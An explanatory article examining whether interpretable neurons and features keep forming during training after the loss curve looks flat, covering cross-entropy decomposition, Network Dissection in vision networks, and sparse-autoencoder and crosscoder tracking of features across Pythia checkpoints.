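# Rare features and the continued growth of interpretable neurons during neural network training

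## What the training loss measures and what counts as an interpretable neuron

A neural network learns by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the loss, a measure of its error. People who train networks follow this process on a single curve, which plots the loss averaged over all examples against the number of training steps. The curve drops steeply at first, then bends and runs almost level for most of the plot. Research on the insides of networks suggests that learning can continue during the level part. In language models, for instance, *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes a small group of neurons that specialises in rare words and gradually separates from the other neurons, most clearly in the later stages of training.

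The training loss can appear to level off while the network is still acquiring specialised neurons. One proposed explanation is that the network is by then learning things that rarely occur, so each one has almost no effect on the loss, which is an average over all the training examples. Testing this explanation requires being precise about what the loss averages and what counts as an interpretable neuron.

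### From one token to the whole curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a half costs 0.69, and one in a hundred costs 4.6. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. The model arrives at its probabilities by way of raw scores, or logits, one for each candidate. If *f_c* is the score of candidate *c* and *y* is the correct candidate, the same loss is

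CE = ln( Σ_c exp(*f_c*) ) − *f_y*

An image classifier uses the same formula, with classes in place of tokens. Assigning equal probability to each of *V* options gives a loss of ln *V*, or about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000.

The aggregate loss, the number on the curve, is the mean of these values over all *n* tokens. Now sort the tokens into kinds: Arabic text, closing brackets, surnames in court reports. Let *q_k* be the fraction of tokens that belong to kind *k*, and *L_k* the mean loss on that kind alone. Then

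*L* = (1/*n*) Σ_i CE_i = Σ_k *q_k* *L_k*

This equality is exact because it only reorders the sum. If 90% of tokens have a loss of 2 nats each and the other 10% have a loss of 5, the aggregate loss is 2.3. An improvement on one kind of text changes the aggregate by that improvement times *q_k*, which is very small for a rare kind. The weights reflect how often each kind occurs in the data, not how much it matters to the people who use the model.

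Pythia is a family of open language models that researchers favour because its makers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) put the validation loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia above 5 nats after the first 1,000 of its 143,000 steps, and at about 2.9 nats at the end. A loss of 2.9 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5.5% for the right token. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so training cannot remove all of this loss. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) note in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that work on scaling laws often describes the loss as *L*∞ + *A x*^(−α), where *x* is model size, data or compute and *L*∞ is a floor. The part above the floor is the excess loss.

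### Three curves that look flat

The power law accounts for the most common flat-looking curve, which is a slow decline. If *x* is the amount of training and α is, for illustration, 0.1, then doubling *x* multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. The second half of a run therefore removes only 7% of the excess that was left at the midpoint. If that excess was 1 nat, the drop is 0.07 nats, which looks flat on a plot whose axis runs from 11 nats down to 3 because it is less than 1% of the height. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss from the same run falls in a straight line. With a curve like this, the learning shows up in full in the loss, and it is an open question whether the decline is made up of very many rare features that each contribute very little.

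A true plateau is a stretch of training where the aggregate loss is flat within measurement error. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained small networks on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Researchers use this toy task because networks often fit the training examples long before they get unseen ones right. In all 20 runs with the prime 31, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000 and every training pair stayed correct, while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed from zero to above 90%. Rarity plays no part in this, because each training pair appears once in the average loss, with equal weight. The optimiser does matter, because it takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving even when the loss barely changes.

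Their working definition of a plateau allows the highest loss in the window to exceed the lowest by 10%. That is reasonable for a toy task but far too generous for a language model. At a loss of 2.9 nats, a fall of nearly 0.3 nats would count as flat, and that is four times the drop in the illustration above. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) reports another small-scale plateau, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher". In one setting, a score for how well the student's features line up with the teacher's rises from 0.03 to 0.99 within 200 updates, while the loss stays near its starting value of one.

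Flat accuracy is weaker evidence than either of these. Accuracy counts an answer as right whenever the correct option has the highest score. With two options, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the correct one both count as right, although the losses are 0.67 and 0.01 nats. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that a network that gets every training example right can have any cross-entropy between zero and that of assigning every option equal probability. Accuracy can therefore stay at its maximum while the loss is still falling, so a plot of accuracy cannot establish that the loss has stopped falling. This is a problem for the older evidence from vision. For example, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tracks interpretable neurons over 3,000,000 training iterations and compares them with validation accuracy, not loss.

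The number of neurons involved in a task can also fall while the curve stays flat. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looks at how Pythia models make verbs agree with their subjects. Performance on the task stays constant while the number of neurons involved tends to shrink until about halfway through training, although two of the 410-million-parameter runs showed a substantial increase instead.

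### Neurons and features

A hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and passes each entry through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one entry of the result. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small detector across the whole image, a neuron is one channel, and vision papers usually call it a unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a scene-classification network whose unit 13 responds to table lamps. A neuron like this, which responds to one concept, is called monosemantic.

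A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron stands for it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. This fraction is the feature frequency, and a feature with a frequency this low is a rare feature.

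The same model has a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts one starts from. A neuron that fires on cats and dogs matches two concepts if the list has "cat" and "dog", but only one if the list has "pet" instead. A count of interpretable neurons therefore means little without the test used to produce it.

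Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many of them, is one way polysemantic neurons can arise. The layer's activity vector **x** is approximately **b** + Σ_i *f_i* **d**_i, where *f_i* is the strength of feature *i* on the current input, **d**_i is its direction and **b** is a constant. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions must overlap, but the network can tolerate this because few features are active at once. For example, the Arabic feature's direction has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which seldom appear in the same passage.

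A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower cross-entropy loss, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee cleaner neurons, and training doesn't generally favor giving a concept its own neuron.

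### Two ways of counting

The older way of counting tests neurons one at a time against labelled concepts. In the standard version for vision models, Network Dissection, people first outline objects such as lamps, dogs and roads in a large set of images. The method then measures how much the regions where each unit fires most strongly overlap with each labelled concept, and counts the unit as a detector if its best overlap passes a threshold. A unit that responds to something missing from the labels scores badly, however selective it is. Language models have no comparable set of outlined concepts, so researchers use substitutes. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) count neurons whose activity correlates strongly with that of some neuron in a separately trained copy of the model. Such recurrence is a reasonable hint that a neuron represents something real in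 the data, but it doesn't show that the neuron matches a named concept.

The other method is to look for features directly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network. It takes the activity vector **x**, computes strengths *f* = ReLU(*W*(**x** − **b**) + **c**) for a large dictionary of candidate features, and rebuilds **x** as the weighted sum of their directions. Bricken and colleagues penalised both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active entries, so that the SAE would use only a few entries on any one token. They built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries from the same 512 neurons. To follow features through training, one can train a new SAE on each checkpoint and match the entries that fire on the same tokens, as Stecher and colleagues did for seven Pythia checkpoints.

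The number of features and the number of interpretable neurons need not change together. When the Arabic feature forms as a direction across 27 neurons, an autoencoder can gain an entry while the number of interpretable neurons stays the same. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. A network may also move an old feature out of a mixture and onto one neuron, which adds an interpretable neuron without adding a feature.

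The clearest evidence that two networks can have the same loss but very different numbers of interpretable neurons comes from rotating a layer. Bau and colleagues multiplied a layer's activity by a random rotation matrix, which mixes all of its units, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer can undo it. In the longer 2017 paper, they retrained the upper layers of a network on top of a rotated layer and accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. An autoencoder could in principle recover the same directions from both networks.

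The number of interpretable features found with an autoencoder depends on the autoencoder's design. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) obtained about 4.5 times as many from the same model by changing the design. The test was a stress test that left out the usual extra training term for reviving dictionary entries that have stopped firing, so the figure overstates the problem in ordinary use. It is still a good reason to distrust comparisons between counts from different tools.

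### The claim

With these terms in place, the rarity explanation comes to three statements:

1. Interpretable neurons keep forming after the aggregate loss has gone flat, or nearly so.
2. The neurons that form late stand for rarer things than the early ones.
3. Their rarity is the reason why the loss curve does not show them.

Any of these statements could be true without the next. On continued formation, Nandan and colleagues found that neurons passing their correlation test made up 4.74% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, at 100,000 steps, 5.56% at 200,000 and 5.71% at 300,000. The share was still growing, but only slightly, by the end. Stecher and colleagues report a sharper slowdown for autoencoder features, with the rate at which new ones appear falling about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. This is limited evidence against the first statement, because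 they count a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens. A feature confined to Arabic script, at 0.13%, would not be counted, so their result describes only how quickly fairly common features appear.

Neurons that become interpretable late in training may detect features that are complex but not rare. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) finds that neurons in vision networks first detect lines, patterns and textures and later detect more complex things, though most settle early. A dog, for example, is visually complex but very common in many image collections. The rare-word neurons in *Emergent Specialization* are more directly relevant to the statement about rare features.

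The causal statement is the hardest to establish. The modular-addition networks improved under a flat loss with no rare examples, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports models that kept refining their representation of the *dominant* feature well after accuracy and loss had saturated. Neurons that form late under a flat loss curve are therefore not enough to show that rarity is the cause. A better test is to measure *L_k*, the loss on only the tokens where the new feature is present. If rarity is the explanation, *L_k* should fall clearly as the neuron forms, while the aggregate loss barely moves because *q_k* is so small. If *L_k* does not move either, something other than rarity is keeping the curve flat.

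## Counting interpretable neurons during the training of vision networks

Image networks are well suited to checking whether interpretable neurons keep forming late in training, because labelled pictures make neurons easy to test. Studies of these networks also offer some evidence on whether the late neurons represent rarer things. They can't show that rarity is why the loss curve looks flat, because the researchers compared their neuron counts only with accuracy, or with no measure of performance. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2024 and uses networks that are small by present standards, so it is more useful as history than as a guide to current systems.

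### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

Most of these studies use or adapt Network Dissection, which starts with Broden, a collection of labelled pictures that Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing datasets. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but a texture or scene label applies to the whole picture. Bau and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than 10 pictures, but the coverage is still uneven, with an average of 38 pictures per type of scene and 59,250 per colour.

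The trained network processes every picture, and the method records how active each unit is at each location. For unit *k* it finds the activity level *T_k* that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole collection, so that P(*a_k* > *T_k*) = 0.005. A convolutional layer's activity map is coarser than the picture, so the method enlarges the map by interpolation and keeps the region at or above *T_k*. Call this region *M_k*, and let *L_c* be the region that carries the label *c*. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas added up over the pictures:

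IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M_k* ∩ *L_c*| / Σ |*M_k* ∪ *L_c*|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 2,000 and the two share 300, the union is 2,700 pixels and the IoU is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. A unit counts as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, and it is labeled with that concept. A layer's number of "unique detectors" is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count as one.

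The 0.04 cutoff is lenient. When a unit's region and the concept's region are the same size, an 8% overlap is enough to pass. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In their study, human raters found 194 of 256 units interpretable in the deepest convolutional layer of one network. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, so counts for deep layers deserve more trust.

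A neuron can pass the test without being monosemantic. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer second version of the study, shows one unit that responds to both horses and dogs and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. The method gives each unit a single label and counts it like any other detector.

The fixed 0.5% also limits how rare a concept can be if its neurons are to pass the test. Suppose a concept covers a fraction *c* of the total image area, with *c* below 0.005. Even a perfect detector's region covers 0.005 of the area, so its score can be at most about *c*/0.005, which is below 0.04 when *c* is under 0.0002. (The limit is approximate because the sums skip pictures with no labels of the concept's category.) The test would therefore miss most neurons for concepts that fill less than about 0.02% of the image area, however accurate those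 neurons were. This area is measured in Broden, and a concept that is rare there could still be common in the network's training data.

### Ten times the usual training

Bau and colleagues applied this count to snapshots of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, as it learned to sort the 2.4 million photographs of the Places205 dataset into 205 types of scene. They counted detectors among the 256 units of conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer. Detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear at about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 256 photographs, so the network had by then processed about 2.6 million, slightly more than one pass through the data.

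The baseline training run lasts 300,000 iterations, or about 32 passes through the training data. The snapshots continue to 2,400,000 iterations in the first version of the study and 3,000,000 in the second. The experiment looks ideal for finding late neurons because it follows a network for up to ten times as long as its ordinary training.

Both versions describe when detectors first appear, and the second also describes how individual units change, but neither gives a count of detectors at 300,000 iterations or later. The experiment is good evidence that object detectors start to form early, but it doesn't show how many form late.

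Unit 138 was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Units 74 and 108 both detected roads at first, and later one switched to cars and the other to airplanes. Roads probably appear in more kinds of scene than airplanes do, so the switch to airplanes is consistent with the rarity explanation. But these are only two units out of 256, and the study doesn't report how common roads or airplanes are in Places205. A count of detecting units would also miss these switches, because the number of units stays the same while the concepts change.

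### Different counts at the same accuracy

The number of detectors can change for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The full random rotation of conv5 removed 80% of the unique detectors, but if the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's predictions and its loss on every picture stay the same. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found that the count fell further as the rotation grew, so alignment between concepts and single units comes in degrees. In principle, a layer could slowly rotate toward alignment late in training and gain interpretable neurons while the loss stayed flat, without this having anything to do with rare concepts.

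Ordinary training choices have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.5% instead of 50.0%. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%. Different random starting weights, however, led to similar counts.

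The width of the layer matters too. Bau and colleagues tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with a simple averaging step. Accuracy on Places365, a related set of scene photographs, was about half a percentage point lower than for the standard AlexNet, yet the layer had many more unique detectors. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units didn't significantly increase the number further. Bau and colleagues suggest that either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts or scene classification has no use for more. The extra detectors didn't visibly improve average accuracy, which is what one would expect if they stood for rare things, but also if they were redundant. Since the upper layers changed as well, width may not be the only cause of the increase in detectors.

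The training data and the task influence which concepts neurons detect. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors. The second version of the study also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, and continued its training on Places365. In conv5, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. A unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in the Places photographs of pastures and corrals. The number of object detectors first dropped and then kept rising. These changes fit the idea that neurons come to detect concepts that occur often enough to be useful, but the task changed along with the frequencies, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

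### Generators, residual networks and transformers

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Generated pictures have no human labels, so a separate segmentation model outlines the objects in them. The extended method also sets a separate activity threshold for each pair of unit and concept, instead of using the fixed 0.5%. In a generator of bedroom pictures, the number of units that matched objects, the number of kinds of object with a matching unit, and the average IoU all rose during training.

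Some of this rise may come from the images themselves. The generator starts out producing low-resolution images, and the segmentation model can mislabel unrealistic images, a problem the researchers describe in an older GAN. A GAN's loss also depends on how well the opposing network is doing at the time, so the result is weak evidence about plateaus.

*Concept-Monitor* follows a ResNet-18 classifier as it trains for 40 epochs, or passes, over 365,000 pictures from Places365. It names neurons using a model that matches images with words, so nobody has to outline things in the images by hand. After the first epoch, all the neurons in the last block of layers still respond to simple patterns and textures. Of the three neurons the study tracks in detail, two reached their final concept by epoch 10 and kept it for the rest of training.

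The early texture phase conflicts with the AlexNet experiment, in which conv5 units showed no sign of detecting textures or materials before objects. The timing of the snapshots may explain part of the difference. With batches of 256 pictures, the first ResNet snapshot comes after about 1,400 iterations, long before object detectors appeared in AlexNet. The naming method is a less likely cause, because *Concept-Monitor* reports consistent observations when Network Dissection is used for naming.

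In the most recent of these studies, *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues looked for features rather than neurons. They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. For each layer and checkpoint, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 entries on the vector that summarises the whole picture. They called a feature class-specific if its activity for one class was more than twice its activity for any other.

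| Epoch | Class-specific features | All active features | Class-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

The last two totals exceed 960, so they must combine entries from more than one autoencoder, and the share is a safer guide than the raw count. Most of the increase comes in the first 100 epochs, but the share is still rising slowly at the end.

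Of all the vision results, this one gives the most support to the idea that later features are rarer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so a feature confined to one class appears in about 0.1% of pictures, whereas a common texture can appear in a large fraction. However, Järve and colleagues treat an entry as dead unless it fires on more than 0.1% of the test pictures, which leaves out features that cover only part of a class. They also don't compare the counts with the classification loss, and they note that stronger claims would need repeated runs.

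Järve and colleagues also tracked the layer in which each feature is easiest to detect. Deep layers settled earlier and more firmly than shallow ones. Features moved between layers mostly early in training and mostly toward the input, by about 2.5 layers on average where the movement was strongest. A count from a single layer, such as conv5, can therefore change simply because features have moved into or out of that layer.

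Both *Concept-Monitor* and the transformer study lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve during training. Smaller steps move the weights less, so some of the late stability may come from the schedule, and the network may still have had more to learn.

### Why the average neuron can become less clear

These counts mostly rise during training, but another measure falls. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) builds on an experiment in which people look at pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more. If people choose correctly, the unit's behaviour makes sense to them, whether or not they have a word for it.

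Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the people with a model of how similar two pictures look. Take the new picture that activates the unit strongly, and let Δ₊ be its average similarity to the strong examples minus its average similarity to the weak ones. Let Δ₋ be the same difference for the other new picture. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

*p* = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α = 0.16 is a constant that they fitted to human results. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices, and guessing gives 0.5. The scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human performance on the same units, close to the 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. As a further test, they used the score to pick out the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and 236 new participants did best on the first group and worst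 on the second.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have lower average scores, and they report the same relation during the training of a model. The relation across models could have other explanations, because the models differ in design and training data. For example, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a web page that accompanies the paper, shows that convolutional and linear layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers, so a model's average depends on its mix of layers. The mix of layers is a less plausible explanation for the relation during training, because the architecture stays the same.

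The average interpretability score can fall while the number of unique detectors rises. Suppose ten units all respond to vertical stripes early in training. Their top pictures look alike, so the average score is high, but there is only one unique detector. If six of these units later detect six different objects and the other four respond to mixtures, the number of unique detectors rises to six while the average score falls. The score may also favour simple patterns, since two pictures of stripes usually look more alike than two pictures of cars from different angles. Zimmermann and colleagues' result therefore rules out the idea that training steadily makes the typical neuron clearer, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that interpretable neurons keep forming, which is about the count.

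The number of interpretable neurons has no fixed relation to accuracy. *Concept-Monitor* tests an extra training term that rewards the network for covering a wide range of concepts. In ResNet-18, this term raised the average number of interpretable neurons in the second-to-last layer from 106 to 148, and accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3%. In the larger ResNet-50, the number fell from 544 to 361, but accuracy still rose slightly, from 49.1% to 49.3%.

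### Whether networks need their selective neurons

A neuron can match a concept very well and still be of little use to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made this objection in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They ablated units, fixing their activity so that they no longer carried information, and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. A unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted the drop in accuracy.

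In *On the Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that class-selective neurons in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet appeared within the first few epochs, then quickly became less common, though they never disappeared. Ablating them was harmful in that early phase. Suppressing selectivity early also interfered with training, while suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. This suggests that many of the selective neurons in a finished network remain from early training, rather than being useful neurons that accumulated slowly. The growing share of class-specific features in the vision transformer is compatible with this, because those features are directions across many neurons and can become more common while selective single neurons become rarer.

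The main reply came from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, and that selectivity poorly predicts the overall effect. But they found that removing a unit significantly reduced accuracy on specific classes, and that selectivity predicted well how important a unit was to an individual class. Overall accuracy hides this for the same reason that the aggregate loss hides progress on rare tokens. With 205 equally common classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on one class and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points.

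Experiments on generators show the effect of removing units more directly. Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that generates pictures of conference rooms, and most of the people vanished. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. The researchers chose each set for its causal effect because they had found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. To compare rare objects with common ones, they divided each effect by the average amount of that object in the pictures, a correction that overall accuracy lacks.

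## Tracking features and neurons during language model pretraining

The language studies have no labelled pictures to test neurons against, so most of them extract features from each checkpoint and match them to the features at the next. Their results mainly suggest that features form early, with most of the features these methods detect already present after the first 1 or 2% of training. The features' directions keep changing after that, and some features keep getting stronger. The best evidence that something new forms late comes from a few neurons with an unusually large effect on rare words.

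### Following one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

The entries of a sparse autoencoder come in no particular order, so entry 412 at step 1,000 does not correspond to entry 412 at step 10,000. Matching entries by content is also error-prone. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

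Stecher and colleagues match features across checkpoints by what they respond to. They run the same 20,000 token positions through every checkpoint and record each feature's activity. For each feature *u* at one checkpoint and *v* at the next, they compute the correlation *r*(*u*, *v*) between their activities. They then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and keep only the pairs with *r* of at least 0.5. They count a feature as born if it has no partner at the previous checkpoint and as dead if it has none at the next.

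When a match fails, the method therefore records a death and a birth. Suppose that one autoencoder has a single entry for surnames and the next has separate entries for surnames in court reports and in sports news. If neither new entry correlates well enough with the old one, the method records one death and two births, even though the network may not have changed. Narrow features are especially prone to this error, because a feature that fires on 0.5% of the sample has only 100 active positions for estimating the correlation.

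Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. It starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one and trains it briefly on the new checkpoint, with less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. Entries therefore keep their numbers and don't have to be matched between checkpoints. The method relies on activations changing gradually. If *G* bounds the size of the gradient and *L* bounds how fast activations change with the weights, a learning rate below ε/(*LG*) moves the activations by less than ε in one step. This motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because neighbouring checkpoints can be 1,000 steps apart. An entry can also change its meaning while keeping its number, which Xu and colleagues observed in some of the 256 features they sampled. Because the dictionary stays the same size throughout,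 SAE-Track is better suited to studying how features change than to counting them.

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied one to 32 snapshots of Pythia. For a token *x*, let **a**^θ(*x*) be the activity vector at snapshot θ. The crosscoder combines all the snapshots into one set of feature strengths and then rebuilds each snapshot separately:

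**f**(*x*) = σ( Σ_θ *W*_enc^θ **a**^θ(*x*) + **b** )

**â**^θ(*x*) = *W*_dec^θ **f**(*x*) + **b**^θ

Here σ sets weak activity to zero. Each feature has one strength per token, which all the snapshots share, and a separate direction for each snapshot. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with a feature's strength times the length of its direction. If a feature doesn't exist at some snapshot, including it adds both error and penalty, so training shrinks its direction there to almost zero. The length of the direction, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each snapshot.

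Ge and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to predict, from one snapshot's activity alone, whether a feature was active. Across snapshots, the classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so the norm is a good guide to how readable a feature is.

Crosscoders have their own biases. The reconstruction error is summed over snapshots, so a feature present in 20 snapshots can reduce 20 terms of the sum, while one present only in the last four can reduce four. When the dictionary has limited space, this should favour long-lived features over late ones. Crosscoders can also overcount late features. Ge and colleagues found three entries that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more entries, so some features that seem to appear late are updated versions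 of old ones. They saw the splitting mostly in features that fire often, so it is less of a concern for rare ones.

### Word statistics first, features second

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used all 20 published checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run. The largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 entries, and the one for the large model had 32,768.

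Some of the features were already present in the untrained network, whose weights were random. These dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training, and peaked in strength at widely varying times after that.

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these new features exist. Ge and colleagues studied what the network learns in that period by comparing its predictions with two tables estimated from 10 million tokens, one of how often each token occurs and one of how often each token follows each other token. The difference from both tables quickly became small. The training loss also approached the entropy of the distributions in these tables, which is the average loss of a model whose predictions exactly match the table. Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a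 statistical phase followed by a feature phase.

This result suggests that features form outside the steep part of the loss curve, but while the loss is still falling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the validation loss fell by more than 2 nats after step 1,000, during the feature phase.

Another of their measurements shows new features taking up room in the layer. For each feature they computed

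*D_i* = ‖**w**_i‖² / Σ_j (**ŵ**_i · **w**_j)²

where **w**_i is the feature's direction at a given snapshot and **ŵ**_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature that overlaps with no other has *D_i* = 1, and two features of equal length that share a direction have ½ each. The sum over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point at step 1,000, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the small model. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the network compressing its original random features to make room for learned ones.

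Most of the learned features seem to arrive soon after the turning point. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present when its decoder norm is above 0.3, and report that most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the snapshots, or at least 20 of the 32. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the first few hundred steps, so only 20 of the chosen snapshots come from step 2,000 or later. Most of these features must therefore have been present by step 2,000, which is 1.4% of the run. This changes how to read the paper's statement that complex patterns emerge later. Many features appear early and reach their peak strength much later.

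Feature directions take much longer to settle. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and they kept rotating slowly afterwards. Xu and colleagues likewise found that directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the later rotation matters. They replaced the final directions of 51 long-lived features in the 160-million-parameter model with the same features' directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features altogether, which raised it by 0.90. The early directions are therefore useless to the finished network. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the network gained from the rotation, because if all the directions in a layer rotate together, an old direction will fail in the new network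 even if the rotation brought no improvement.

### A falling birth rate and the total number of features

Stecher and colleagues report a 40-fold slowdown in feature births after the first 1,000 steps. They had no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they could only compare that whole period with later training. Some of the early activity also came from new features replacing ones that their autoencoders had found in the untrained network.

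A drop in the birth rate doesn't by itself mean that the total stops growing, because the later period is so much longer. If *b*(*t*) and *d*(*t*) are the births and deaths per step, the number of features after *T* steps is

*N*(*T*) = *N*(0) + ∫₀ᵀ (*b*(*t*) − *d*(*t*)) d*t*

Suppose a network gains one feature per step for 1,000 steps and then one every 40 steps for the remaining 142,000. If it loses none, it gains 1,000 features in the first period and 3,550 in the second. Stecher and colleagues report that the rate at which new features appear falls by roughly another factor of ten later in training. If the rate in the example drops to one every 400 steps after step 10,000, the network gains about 560 features after the first 1,000 steps, which is still more than half as many as it gained during them.

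In their data, however, the total doesn't grow. They trained autoencoders on four of the 12 layers of the 160-million-parameter model and counted the active features at seven checkpoints:

| Step | Active features, four layers | Without layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 2,657 |
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 2,440 |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 2,768 |
| 40,000 | 3,054 | 2,476 |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 2,503 |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 2,256 |
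| 143,000 | 2,408 | 2,371 |

The total number of active features peaks at step 10,000 and ends well below its starting point. Most of the late drop comes from layer 11, where the count falls from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The combined count for the other three layers ends close to its value at step 1,000. The untrained network has more active features than the finished one, so the total can't be a count of what the network has learned.

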